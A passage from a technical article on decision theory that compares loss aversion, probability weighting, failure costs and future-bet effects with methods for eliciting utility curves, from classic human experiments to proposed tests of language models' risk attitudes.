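so its threshold is two thirds. Wealth does not appear in the equation, so the threshold is the same at every level. The chain halves the utility step with each further unit and returns

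u(w) = 2 · (1 − 0.5^w),

an exponential function with an absolute risk aversion of ln 2, or 0.69.

This function gives wrong predictions for larger prizes. It stays below 2, and losing one unit from a wealth of 0 lowers it by 2, so it predicts that the agent at that wealth would never risk a unit on a coin flip, however large the prize. The real agent accepts whenever the prize is more than two units.

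Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured loss aversion in 25 graduate students. The median student wanted a prize of $61 before accepting an even chance of losing $25, and $202 before risking $100. For losses between $25 and $150, the required prize was 1.9 to 2.4 times the loss, and the ratio was lowest for the largest loss. A concave utility function over wealth would make the ratio rise with the stake.

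Tversky and Kahneman also tested loss aversion against curvature. They asked students what prize would make an even chance of losing $50 or winning the prize as attractive as an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. The median answer was $112, so the students wanted to win $62 more in return for risking $30 more. The experimenters then added $70 to every sum, so that no outcome was a loss. The students now compared an even chance of $50 or $120 with an even chance of $20 or a larger prize, and the median answer was $149. They wanted only $29 more at the upper end in return for giving up $30 at the lower end. An extra $70 of wealth should hardly change anyone's utility function, so the students were probably reacting to the losses themselves. In a second pair of problems, the extra gain they required per dollar given up fell less, from about $2.00 to $1.35.

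The chain goes wrong because the reference point moves with the agent's wealth. If it stayed at a wealth of 0, the threshold would be two thirds at 0 and one half everywhere else. The chain would then return a line with a slope of 2 below zero and 1 above it, which is correct, because loss aversion with a fixed reference point is a kink in the utility of wealth. In Barkan and colleagues' coding experiment, most models' risk aversion was roughly constant from −2 upwards, without a peak at 0. A reference point fixed at the starting balance therefore does not explain this pattern, but one that moved with each contract could.

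### Weighted probabilities

An agent may also give its chance of winning a weight that differs from the probability. In rank-dependent theories, the better outcome of a bet gets a weight π(p) and the worse outcome gets the rest, 1 − π(p). With linear utility, the agent is indifferent to a unit bet when π(p) is one half. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the function

π(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

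to their students' choices and found a median γ of 0.61 for gains. This function gives an even chance a weight of only 0.42, and it reaches one half at a probability of about 64.5%.

An observer who records a threshold of 64.5% at every level of wealth recovers almost the same curve as for the risk-neutral agent that overstated its confidence by 15 points. The curve again predicts that the agent that weights probabilities would refuse to risk two units on a coin flip, however large the prize. But it would accept if the prize were at least about 2.8 units, and it would accept the same ratio of prize to loss at any scale.

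An observer who knew the weighting function would only have to convert each threshold into its weight before starting the chain. Vaidanis and Kountouris write the indifference equation for this case with π(p) in place of p. For the agent above, every converted threshold is one half and the chain returns a straight line. But from unit bets alone, the observer cannot learn the weighting function, just as they cannot detect a gap between stated and operative confidence.

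The size of the effect also depends on which weighting formula is right. In *The Probability Weighting Function*, Prelec (1998) derives a different formula, π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), from conditions on preferences. With α = 0.65, a value he uses for illustration, the threshold is about 57%. Tversky and Kahneman weight gains and losses separately, and the two weights in a bet that can win or lose need not add up to 1. Their median estimate for losses is γ = 0.69. With both functions and no loss aversion, the threshold is about 53%, because the agent discounts its chance of losing almost as much as its chance of winning. Adding their median loss aversion of 2.25 raises the threshold to about 79%.

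For people, separate weights for winning and losing fit better than the rank-dependent rule. All 25 students in Tversky and Kahneman's study gave an even chance less than half of the full weight, both as a chance of winning and as a chance of losing. Under the rank-dependent rule this is impossible, because if the chance of winning weighs less than half, the chance of losing must weigh more than half. The figure of 64.5% therefore describes an agent that follows the rank-dependent rule, and probably not these students.

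Unlike curvature, probability weighting can make an agent bolder. According to Prelec, estimated weighting functions typically overweight chances below about one third and underweight larger ones. Tversky and Kahneman found that the median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14 and a 95% chance at $78. A rank-dependent agent with linear utility and γ = 0.61 would take a bet that wins nine units or loses one at a confidence of about 3%, although the bet breaks even only at 10%. The utility curve recovered from the agent's unit bets predicts a threshold of 45% for the same bet.

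Not everyone regards such weighting as a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting at least one. Under expected utility theory, both must have a concave utility function. Under risk-weighted expected utility, which the philosopher Lara Buchak proposed in 2013, the second drinker has a linear utility function, and a separate risk function represents her caution. If that function is p², her threshold for a unit bet is the square root of one half, or about 71%.

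### A price on failure

A programmer may dislike writing broken code for reasons that have nothing to do with the fee. Suppose that an agent with linear utility counts each failure as a further loss of one unit. It is indifferent when

p · 1 = (1 − p) · (1 + 1),

which is the loss-averse agent's equation, so the chain returns the same exponential function. If success is worth an extra unit instead, the threshold is one third and the agent appears to seek risk.

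Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that betting might have a value of its own, but thought a "specific utility of gambling" could not be formulated without contradiction at the level of their axioms. Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, made what they believed was the first systematic attempt to measure it. They offered people bets with even chances of two small sums, and varied a sure sum until each participant found it hard to choose between the sure sum and the bet. They took the utility of gambling to be that sure sum minus the bet's average payoff, and assumed that people maximise expected money plus this extra value.

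The economist Jacob Marschak pointed out that everyone who maximises expected utility also fits this model. A person with a concave utility function accepts a sure sum smaller than a gamble's average payoff in place of the gamble, and the measure records the difference as a dislike of gambling. Separating a taste for gambling from curvature in the utility function therefore requires further evidence.

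Royden and colleagues looked for that evidence by predicting other choices. Their model predicted choices better than expected money did for eight sailors, but worse for five students. They left out three more students who always chose the option with more expected money. The sailors had also taken part in Suppes and Walsh's earlier experiment, and where the two models disagreed, the results favoured the curved utility functions from that experiment. Only two people, both students, liked gambling on every bet, and nobody disliked it on every bet, so a single constant for the pleasure or pain of gambling would describe hardly anyone.

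Expected utility theory can accommodate an aversion to failure itself by describing outcomes more fully. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers treat "nothing, with regret" as a different outcome from plain "nothing". One objection is that with enough redescription the theory rules out almost nothing. Another problem is that having three units after a success, after a failure and after declining would be three outcomes with three utilities. The threshold equations at two, three and four units would each contain a different one of these utilities, so they would share no unknowns and the recursion could not link them.

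Language models sometimes appear to value answering for its own sake. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told six models how many points they would score for right, wrong and refused answers. In one setting a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always the best choice, yet the models refused only 6–42% of the time. In that setting, a risk-neutral model that valued answering at half a point would answer whenever its confidence exceeded 50%. Alternatively, the scores may have had little effect on what the models chose. In either case, thresholds would understate the models' aversion to losing points.

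### Bets still to come

In a series of bets, winning or losing also changes the position from which the agent faces the rest. Let V(w) be the value of having wealth w with the remaining bets still ahead. At the threshold, the agent is indifferent between continuing from w and taking its chances on w + 1 or w − 1:

V(w) = (1 − p_T(w)) · V(w−1) + p_T(w) · V(w+1).

This is the indifference equation with V in place of u, so the chain returns V. The difference between V and u is harmless in two cases, provided the later bets do not depend on the agent's wealth and the agent learns nothing from its results. If utility is linear, the later bets add the same expected profit at every wealth level, so V(w) is w plus a constant. If utility is exponential, the agent accepts the same later bets whatever its wealth, so V is u times a positive constant. The chain removes both constants because they only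 change the scale of utility.

For most other functions, V and u have different shapes. For example, an agent that cares about its final profit and counts a final loss double has a threshold on the last bet of two thirds at a wealth of 0 and one half elsewhere. Now suppose one more bet will follow, on which its confidence is equally likely to be 30% or 90%.

| Wealth | Threshold on the last bet | Threshold with one more bet to come |
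|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 0 | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 51.2% |

The possibility of a later gain or loss smooths the kink at zero. The agent's preferences over final profit are the same in both columns, but an observer who pooled decisions from both stages would recover neither curve.

The effect is larger when a bet decides whether there will be any more. Suppose a client dismisses a contractor after one failure, and the future contracts are worth F units to the contractor. A contractor with linear utility is indifferent when

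p · (1 + F) − (1 − p) · 1 = F,

so its threshold is (1 + F)/(2 + F). If F is one unit, that is again two thirds, and an observer would once more recover the exponential function.

Accepting a contract can also teach an agent what it is able to do. Suppose a risk-neutral agent can do either every contract of some kind or none of them, and n more will follow the first. If it accepts the first and succeeds, it earns one unit on that contract and on each of the others. If it fails, it loses one unit and declines the rest. It should accept the first contract at any confidence above 1/(n + 2), which is 10% when n = 8. An observer who ignored the value of the information would conclude that the agent was strongly risk seeking.

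Both effects are possible in Barkan and colleagues' design. A model finds out whether it could have solved a contract only if it accepts. Experimenting is less useful in this design than in the example, because the nine tasks are different and success on one is weak evidence of success on the next. The prompts never state how many contracts remain, so the models may have treated each one as the last. Since every fitted threshold was above one half, the value of learning cannot explain the models' apparent caution, but it could have hidden some of it. The value of learning might also contribute to the fall in acceptance over the nine contracts, if the models expected the series to end soon.

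### Bets that tell the explanations apart

Each of the four departures can produce a threshold of two thirds at every level of wealth, and so can a curved utility function. The table shows what five such agents, all with a wealth of 0, would require on other bets. The weighting agent follows the rank-dependent rule with γ = 0.59, which raises its threshold from 64.5% to 67%.

| Agent | Win 1 or lose 1 | Win 2 or lose 2 | Win 9 or lose 1 | A sure 1, or a chance of 2 or nothing | Win 1 or lose 1, announced as the last bet |
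|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility | 67% | 80% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Losses count double | 67% | 67% | 18% | 50% | 67% |
| Weighted probabilities | 67% | 67% | 3% | 67% | 67% |
| Failure costs an extra unit | 67% | 60% | 18% | 67% | 67% |
| Failure ends future bets worth one unit | 67% | 60% | 18% | 67% | 50% |

Doubling the stakes distinguishes the exponential agent from the others. Vaidanis and Kountouris prove that with any strictly concave utility function, the threshold for an even bet rises with the stake. For an agent with a fixed cost of failure, the threshold falls towards one half, because that cost matters less as the stake grows. Probability weighting and loss aversion without curvature leave the threshold unchanged.

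Bets at long odds identify an agent that weights probabilities. Vaidanis and Kountouris also prove that a utility function is strictly concave exactly when the threshold for every bet is above the break-even point. An agent that accepts a bet at 3% confidence when the break-even point is 10% therefore cannot have a concave utility function, however cautious it is about unit bets. Some methods of measuring utility keep the probabilities the same so that the weights cancel.

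A choice between a sure unit and a chance of two or nothing leads to the same levels of wealth as a unit bet offered to an agent that already has one unit, and only the reference point differs. An agent that cares about total wealth must have the same threshold in both cases, while the loss-averse agent sees no losses in the first and becomes risk neutral. This is Tversky and Kahneman's test with the $70 reduced to one unit. It works only if the agent does not immediately count the sure unit as its own.

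The observer can isolate the value of future bets by announcing how many remain. If the observer also reveals whether the agent would have succeeded, even on bets it declines, the agent has no incentive to accept a bet just to learn from it. Revealing this would be easy in the coding experiment, because Barkan and colleagues already knew which problems each model could solve.

Real agents may combine several departures, so their answers will not match any single row of the table. For example, a loss-averse agent that also loses a fixed amount of utility whenever it fails would have a threshold that falls as the stake grows but stays well above one half. The observer would need to test several stakes and several ratios of prize to loss to estimate each effect.

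### What the thresholds still predict

All five agents in the table accept and decline the same unit bets, so an observer does not need to choose between these explanations to predict whether the agent will take the next one. The thresholds that Barkan and colleagues fitted are therefore useful to anyone offering more $1 contracts under the same conditions. If a utility function is only a convenient way to represent choices, the curve correctly summarises those decisions.

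*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that such regularities extend further. Models steered a drone through uncertain wind, assessed patients and managed investments, in each case judging the risk as information arrived and then making a decision. The researchers tested whether each model kept a stable boundary between judged risk and decision within a task, and whether cautious models were cautious in all three. They conclude that models have acquired stable attitudes to risk. If so, a model's thresholds in one task would help to predict how it compares with other models in another. But loss aversion, probability weighting or a dislike of failure could equally well produce a stable boundary, so finding one does not justify extending a recovered curve to bets of other sizes.

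Evidence from people suggests caution about extending predictions even to other kinds of bet. Tversky and Kahneman compared the cash values that their students placed on different gambles. The average correlation was 0.55 between values for the same gamble in different sessions, and 0.41 between values for different gambles of the same type. It was only 0.05 between likely gains and unlikely losses, two types for which most students were risk averse. A student who was especially cautious about one type was hardly more likely than other students to be especially cautious about the other.

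## Other ways to build a utility curve from indifferences

In a chain of unit bets, the stake stays the same and the agent's confidence varies from task to task. Experimenters who built utility curves for people usually fixed the chances and varied the money instead. Their methods differ in what a person has to match and in whether each answer is used to set the next question. When researchers used several methods on the same person, the resulting curves often differed.

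### Dice bets with known odds

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reported the first published experiment to derive a utility scale from real bets. The subjects were ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen, who received a dollar to gamble with at each session. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes the design. A card showed a poker-dice hand, such as 66431, and a prize. A subject could refuse the bet or roll five dice, winning the prize if the roll beat the hand and losing 5 cents if it didn't. The experimenters announced the chance of winning, which ranged from 67% for the weakest hand to 1% for the strongest.

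For each card, Mosteller and Nogee looked for the prize at which a subject accepted the bet half of the time. They varied the prize and not the odds because most people are more familiar with money than with probabilities. They gave refusing the bet a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. If a subject is indifferent to a bet with a chance p of winning M, then

p · u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p)/p.

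This utility equals the odds against winning, the same expression as the factor in the unit-bet chain. A card with a one in three chance of winning gives the sum with a utility of 2, and a card with a one in six chance gives the sum with a utility of 5. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount would want 10 cents on the first card and 25 cents on the second. Seven cards gave the sums with utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101, and Mosteller and Nogee joined the points with straight lines.

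Every dice bet has the same possible loss of 5 cents, so each prize is compared directly with that loss. A mistake about one card therefore distorts only one point, whereas in the unit-bet chain it would carry over to later steps. The drawback is that the curve describes winnings on a single bet, regardless of how much money the subject already has. Choices may have depended on that amount, and the data contain some evidence that they did.

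Mosteller and Nogee obtained utility curves for all but one of their subjects, a student whose choices were too erratic. The students tended to be risk averse and the Guardsmen risk seeking. The Harvard Crimson reported that the students insisted on fair odds before they would bet, while the Guardsmen bet even when the odds were unfair. The experimenters then used the curves to predict choices in more complicated bets, with one prize for beating the weaker of two cards and another for beating both. They wrote that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

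Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, set out to improve on this experiment. They object that finding an indifference point and calculating a utility from it does not show that the subject maximises expected utility. This objection also applies to unit-bet thresholds. They point out that almost every choice was between gambling and not gambling, so the design maximised any distortion from a taste or distaste for gambling. Finally, the calculation assumes that subjects believed the announced odds, a problem Mosteller and Nogee had recognised. One could just as well assume that utility is proportional to money and use the same bets to calculate the subjects' own probabilities.

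### Equal steps from an even-odds event

Davidson and colleagues needed an event that each subject considered exactly as likely to happen as not. A coin was unsuitable, because in pilot studies people often preferred to win on heads. The experimenters had dice made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and checked that swapping the syllables made no difference to a subject's choices. If a subject is then indifferent between a gamble that pays A on ZOJ and B on ZEJ and one that pays C on ZOJ and D on ZEJ,

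½ · u(A) + ½ · u(B) = ½ · u(C) + ½ · u(D),

and therefore u(A) − u(C) = u(D) − u(B). Each indifference shows that two steps in utility are equal.

The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and a utility of 1 to winning 6 cents. They then looked for a larger loss, c, such that the subject was indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even chance of winning 6 cents or losing c. This gives ½ · 1 + ½ · u(−c) = −1, so losing c has a utility of −3. With c known, another pair of gambles identified the win with a utility of 3, and further pairs identified the sums with utilities of −5 and 5. The event stayed the same throughout while the money varied, and each sum depended on the ones found before it.

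Only the first step involved a sure sum. To find out whether a taste for gambling had distorted c, the experimenters checked it again with a choice between two gambles. They had to adjust it for a third of the subjects, usually by one cent.

The subjects were nineteen Stanford students who gambled with $2 in chips. According to Moscati, they made the same choice every time they saw the same pair of gambles, so the experimenters could not use the 50% rule. They instead looked for the point at which one extra cent reversed a preference, which gave a lower and an upper limit for each sum. The gap between these limits grew along the chain, from 1 cent for every subject at a utility of −3 to between 4 and 13 cents at a utility of 5.

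The design could show that a subject had no utility function of the required kind, which a list of unit-bet thresholds cannot do. Each subject's curve implied answers to further choices, and the subject failed if any answer differed. Fifteen of the nineteen passed. Two of the others did not want to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and chose erratically. Eight subjects repeated the experiment days or weeks later, and seven gave much the same answers.

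Ten of the fifteen curves were concave for losses and convex for wins. For the first subject, the loss with a utility of −3 was between 10 and 11 cents, and the win with a utility of 5 was between 14 and 18 cents. If utility had been proportional to money, the loss would have been 14 cents and the win 26 cents.

Once the experimenters had a subject's utilities, they could also measure the subject's beliefs about probabilities. They offered seven subjects bets on a die that could land on only four sides, each with a true probability of 25%. Five gave consistent answers, and four of those five chose as if the probability were below 25%. The sample is tiny, but if these subjects were typical, a curve calculated from announced odds would be wrong.

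### Certainty equivalents and selling prices

In the certainty-equivalence method, the observer fixes a gamble and varies a sure sum until the person finds the two equally good. If the gamble's worst outcome has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, a sure sum that is as good as a chance p of the best outcome has utility p. The observer can repeat this with other values of p and the same two outcomes, so that no answer depends on another. Alternatively, the observer can use only even chances and find successive midpoints in utility, as in Blavatskyy's least-error procedure, but then later questions depend on earlier answers.

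One way to obtain certainty equivalents is to ask people for prices. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) estimated the utility of one sum of money at each stage by asking two Yale students for the lowest price at which they would sell wagers that paid between nothing and 100 cents. In this procedure, now called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a random draw then sets an offer. The student sells the wager for that amount if it is at least the stated price, and otherwise plays the wager. Students do best to state their true price, because a lower one risks selling for too little and a higher one risks missing a good offer. If nothing has a utility of 0 and 100 cents has a utility of 1, a student who asks 40 cents for an even chance of either assigns 40 cents a utility of one half. The two students behaved more consistently with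 expected utility as they became used to the task.

However, the prices people put on bets do not always match the choices they make between them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, offered people pairs of bets, one with a better chance of winning and the other with a larger prize. People who chose the bet with the better chance often put a higher price on the other. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people setting a price start from the amount to win and adjust it downwards, but have no such starting point when choosing. A utility curve calculated from a person's prices could therefore predict the opposite of what that person chooses.

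### Probability equivalents

The probability-equivalence method fixes the sums of money and varies the chance of winning until the agent is indifferent. For example, an agent might find $400 as good as an 87% chance of $1,000. Health researchers call this method the standard gamble and use it to value states of health. No question depends on an earlier answer, because every gamble has the same best and worst outcomes.

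A unit-bet threshold is also a probability equivalent, so evidence about how people answer probability-equivalence questions is more relevant to the threshold method than evidence about prices or sure sums. However, the bet's best and worst outcomes change with the agent's wealth, so the observer has to link the answers in a chain.

In both equivalence methods, one of the two options is usually certain, and people tend to overvalue certainty. McCord and de Neufville's lottery-equivalent method, published in 1986, replaces the sure sum with a second gamble. Suppose a person finds a 75% chance of $400 as good as a 60% chance of $1,000, and each gamble otherwise pays nothing. If u(0) = 0, then 0.75 · u(400) = 0.60 · u(1000), so $400 has 80% of the utility of $1,000. The method avoids certain options but still relies on the stated probabilities.

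### The trade-off method

In 1996, Wakker and Deneffe, in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a method that makes the probabilities irrelevant. The observer chooses an uncertain event and two sums, r and a larger one R, that a person may receive if the event does not happen. The observer also chooses a starting sum, x₀, and then looks for a larger sum, x₁, such that the person is indifferent between

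- x₁ if the event happens and r if it does not, and
- x₀ if the event happens and R if it does not.

If the person gives the event a probability P, the indifference means that

P · u(x₁) + (1 − P) · u(r) = P · u(x₀) + (1 − P) · u(R),

which rearranges to

P · [u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = (1 − P) · [u(R) − u(r)].

The observer now puts x₁ in the place of x₀ and looks for a sum x₂ that restores indifference. This gives

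P · [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = (1 − P) · [u(R) − u(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal and P cancels. The step in utility from x₀ to x₁ therefore equals the step from x₁ to x₂, and repeating the procedure gives as many equal steps as the observer wants. The event serves the same purpose as the nonsense-syllable die, but its probability does not have to be one half, or even known.

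Decision weights cancel for the same reason. If the person weights the event by s instead of its probability, and the alternative by t, every equation has s on the left and t · [u(R) − u(r)] on the right. In rank-dependent theories the weights depend on which outcome is better, so r and R should both be smaller than x₀ or both larger than every sum in the series. In prospect theory, where gains and losses have separate weights, the sums should also be all gains or all losses.

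For example, suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its winnings and the event is a fair coin landing heads. The observer uses r = 9, R = 25 and x₀ = 100. If the agent gives heads a weight of 0.5, its answers are x₁ = 144 and x₂ = 196, whose square roots are 12 and 14. If it gives heads a weight of 0.4, its answers are 169 and 256, whose square roots are 13 and 16. The answers differ, but in both cases the observer correctly concludes that x₁ is halfway in utility between x₀ and x₂.

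The certainty-equivalence method makes the second agent's utility function look more concave than it is. Asked for the sure sum that is as good as an even chance of 100 or 256, the agent would name about 154. The observer would take 154 to be halfway in utility between 100 and 256, but the true midpoint is 169.

The method works even when the value of money depends on whether the event happens. It gives equal steps in the utility of money when the event happens, and the observer can measure the utility of money when it doesn't by swapping the roles of the two cases. But the two scales cannot be compared, so the observer cannot work out the person's probability for the event.

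The table compares these methods with the unit-bet chain.

| Method | What varies until the agent is indifferent | What stays the same | Does one answer feed into the next? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-bet thresholds | Confidence of winning | A stake of one unit | Yes, when the observer links the steps |
| Dice bets | Prize | Loss of 5 cents, and the odds on each card | No |
| Even-odds event | One sum in a pair of gambles | The event | Yes |
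| Certainty equivalents | Sure sum | Best and worst outcomes | No |
| Certainty equivalents, even chances only | Sure sum | The 50% chance | Yes |
| Probability equivalents | Chance of the best outcome | All the sums | No |
| Lottery equivalents | Chance of winning in one of two gambles | Both prizes, and the chance in the other gamble | No |
| Trade-off method | Prize if the event happens | The event, and both sums paid if it does not | Yes |

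The trade-off method also has drawbacks. A person has to compare two gambles at a time, each question starts from the previous answer, and the observer cannot decide in advance how far the series will extend.

### Three methods on the same people

Wakker and Deneffe tried three of these methods on the same people, once with years of life and once with money. In the first experiment, 54 economics students, psychology students and medical residents imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose between two operations before learning which disease it was. How long they would live depended on both the disease and the operation. They were not told the exact probability of either disease. Wakker and Deneffe analysed the answers of 41 people and excluded the rest, mainly because those answers were incomplete or violated the rule that more is better.

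The trade-off questions started at 6 years, and the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The last step is longer than the first, so each additional year was worth less at the end of the range than at the beginning. The same people then answered certainty-equivalence questions with chained even-chance gambles between 6 years and their own longest answer. On average, they found 15.2 years for certain as good as the first gamble, whereas the trade-off method had put the midpoint in utility at 17.0. The chained gambles gave a significantly more concave curve.

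Probability equivalents disagreed much more with the trade-off method. For each intermediate outcome, twenty participants stated what chance of their longest life, with 6 years otherwise, would be as good as getting that outcome for certain. The table compares these answers with the utilities from the trade-off method. It also covers the second experiment, in which people chose between investments whose returns depended on an election.

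| Outcome | Utility from trade-offs | Probability equivalent, years of life | Probability equivalent, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.358 |
| Second step | 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.563 |
| Third step | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.793 |

An agent that maximised expected utility would have given the same figures in all three columns. Wakker and Deneffe note that other studies, including one by Hershey and Schoemaker in 1985, had also found very high risk aversion with probability equivalents. They give two reasons for the pattern. People overvalue certainty, which affects both equivalence methods. People also pay more attention to the quantity they have to name, so someone naming a probability thinks more about the risk. The order of the questions may also have contributed, because the trade-off questions always came first so that the other methods could use their answers.

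The difference can change a decision. Suppose a doctor offers a patient 17 years of life for certain or an operation with a 60% chance of 31.5 years and a 40% chance of 6. On the average trade-off curve, the certain 17 years have a utility of 0.5 and the operation 0.6, so the patient should have the operation. On the curve from probability equivalents, the certain 17 years have a utility of 0.698, which is higher than the operation's 0.6, so the patient should refuse the operation.

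### Reconciling the curves

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, tested whether probability weighting explains why the curves differ. They interviewed 47 French economics students about hypothetical sums. The trade-off method, with a one in three chance and a starting sum of 5,000 francs, gave six steps that ended at an average of 26,810 francs.

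The researchers also measured utility without any choices between gambles. They asked students which increase in money would matter as much to them as the first step had, then repeated the question from the new sum. The resulting curve did not differ significantly from the trade-off curve. But the students might have used the same rule of thumb for both tasks, such as adding similar amounts each time, so the researchers also asked 34 of them for certainty equivalents, which use a different format.

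The certainty equivalents again agreed with the trade-off curve for a one in three chance of the highest sum, but not for a two in three chance. Under expected utility, the sure sum that students found as good as the two in three gamble should have had a utility of two thirds. The trade-off curve reaches that utility at about 18,000 francs, but the students' average answer was 13,329 francs. According to other studies, people on average weight a one in three chance about correctly but give a two in three chance a weight of only 0.51. With that weight, the sure sum has a utility of 0.51 and no longer differs significantly from the trade-off curve.

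The correction used one average weighting function for everyone, and it did not work for every method. The researchers also tried lottery equivalents. Under expected utility, the resulting curve partly disagreed with the others, and correcting for probability weights made the disagreement larger. They suspect the cause is again that people focus on the quantity in which they answer, here a probability. They also found these answers noisier than the others. So even an observer who knew how an agent weights probabilities might not be able to correct a curve built by matching probabilities.

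### Relying on a single method

An observer who had used only probability equivalents in the life-duration experiment would not have noticed a problem, because people's average answers rise steadily from 0.535 to 0.875 and give an acceptable utility function. Unit-bet thresholds are even less able to reveal a problem. The observer can detect it only by measuring the same outcomes in another way.

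If the curves differ by more than the noise in the answers, the agent does not maximise the expected value of one utility function in all the tasks, but the difference does not show which curve is right. Wakker and Deneffe's preference for trade-offs relies on theories in which people distort probabilities in the same way from question to question. The agreement that Abdellaoui and colleagues found after their correction supports those theories, but it came from hypothetical choices by a small group of students.

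Using the same method on two agents does not make their utility curves comparable either. Measured by certainty and probability equivalents, people were more risk averse about years of life than about money. Under expected utility, this would mean that their utility for life was more curved. But the trade-off method gave about equally curved utilities for both, so the extra risk aversion came from something other than utility. Similarly, a language model with higher betting thresholds than another does not necessarily have a more concave utility function. It may only depart further from expected utility in that kind of task.

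Two methods can agree just because both invite simple arithmetic. Of the 81 people in Wakker and Deneffe's analysis of response strategies, 16 answered every trade-off question by adding the same amount, which produces a straight utility curve whether or not they valued money or years that way. Twenty people answered the certainty-equivalence questions by calculating averages. A language model that calculates expected values would show the same agreement, although in its case the calculation may be how it really decides.

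### Trade-offs with an agent whose confidence is only reported

The trade-off method does not use stated confidence, so it is useful for an agent that may act on a different confidence from the one it reports. It does require the confidence the agent acts on to stay the same from question to question. Wakker and Deneffe similarly note that people told they will "probably" get an outcome may understand the word differently, as long as each person gives it the same weight every time.

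Suppose a language model has written a function and does not yet know whether it passes the tests. The observer offers the model a choice between two contracts. Contract A pays $10 if the code passes and $4 if it fails. Contract B pays $1 if the code fails and a larger sum, which the observer varies, if it passes. If the model switches from A to B at $14, the observer raises contract A's payment for passing code to $14 and repeats the procedure. If the model now switches at $19, the steps from $10 to $14 and from $14 to $19 are equal in utility, so a dollar in the second range is worth on average four fifths as much as a dollar in the first.

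If the observer offers the contracts only after the model has written the code, a larger prize can't change the model's chance of success by making it try harder. The observer should not reveal the test result or pay anything until the series is over, because a result would change the model's confidence and a payment would change its wealth. Davidson and colleagues postponed payment for a similar reason. With a language model, the observer can also ask every question from exactly the same point in the conversation.

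This design avoids several problems with accepting and declining bets. The model has committed to the task under either contract, so reluctance to answer YES cannot affect the result. A fixed dislike of failure also cancels out, because it lowers the value of both contracts by the same amount. The model might still favour whichever contract comes first, but the observer can reverse the order in half of the questions.

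A single function may not be enough, for example if the model makes the same choice every time. The observer could then combine many functions for which the model states the same confidence, say 70%. A stated 70% must always correspond to the same operative confidence, though that confidence need not be 70%. The curve is still correct if the model always overstates its confidence by 15 points, but the condition fails if it overstates more on some kinds of task than on others.

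The payments also have to affect the model's choices. If contract B paid only $10 for a pass, contract A would be at least as good in every case, and if B paid $1,000, almost any model that responds to money would take it. A model that chose the same contract across that range would have no indifference point to measure. The models that barely reacted to penalties in RiskEval might behave like this. Barkan and colleagues' data can't be used to find indifference points this way because every contract had the same stakes. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues) extends the trade-off method to measure loss aversion when probabilities are unknown, which an observer would need for a model that can go into debt.

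From the curve, the observer can estimate the operative confidence, as Davidson and colleagues did with the four-sided die. Suppose the model switches at $14, $18 and $22. The steps are equal, so utility is linear over that range. If it is also linear between $1 and $4, the first switch means P · 4 = (1 − P) · 3, so the model acted on a confidence of three sevenths, or 43%. If it stated 58%, it exaggerated by 15 points. The 43% is not necessarily the model's belief, because it may include probability weighting, or a difference between the value of money after a success and after a failure. To correct a chain of unit-bet thresholds, the observer would have to repeat the measurement on tasks where the model's stated confidence is close to its threshold, because the exaggeration may be different there.
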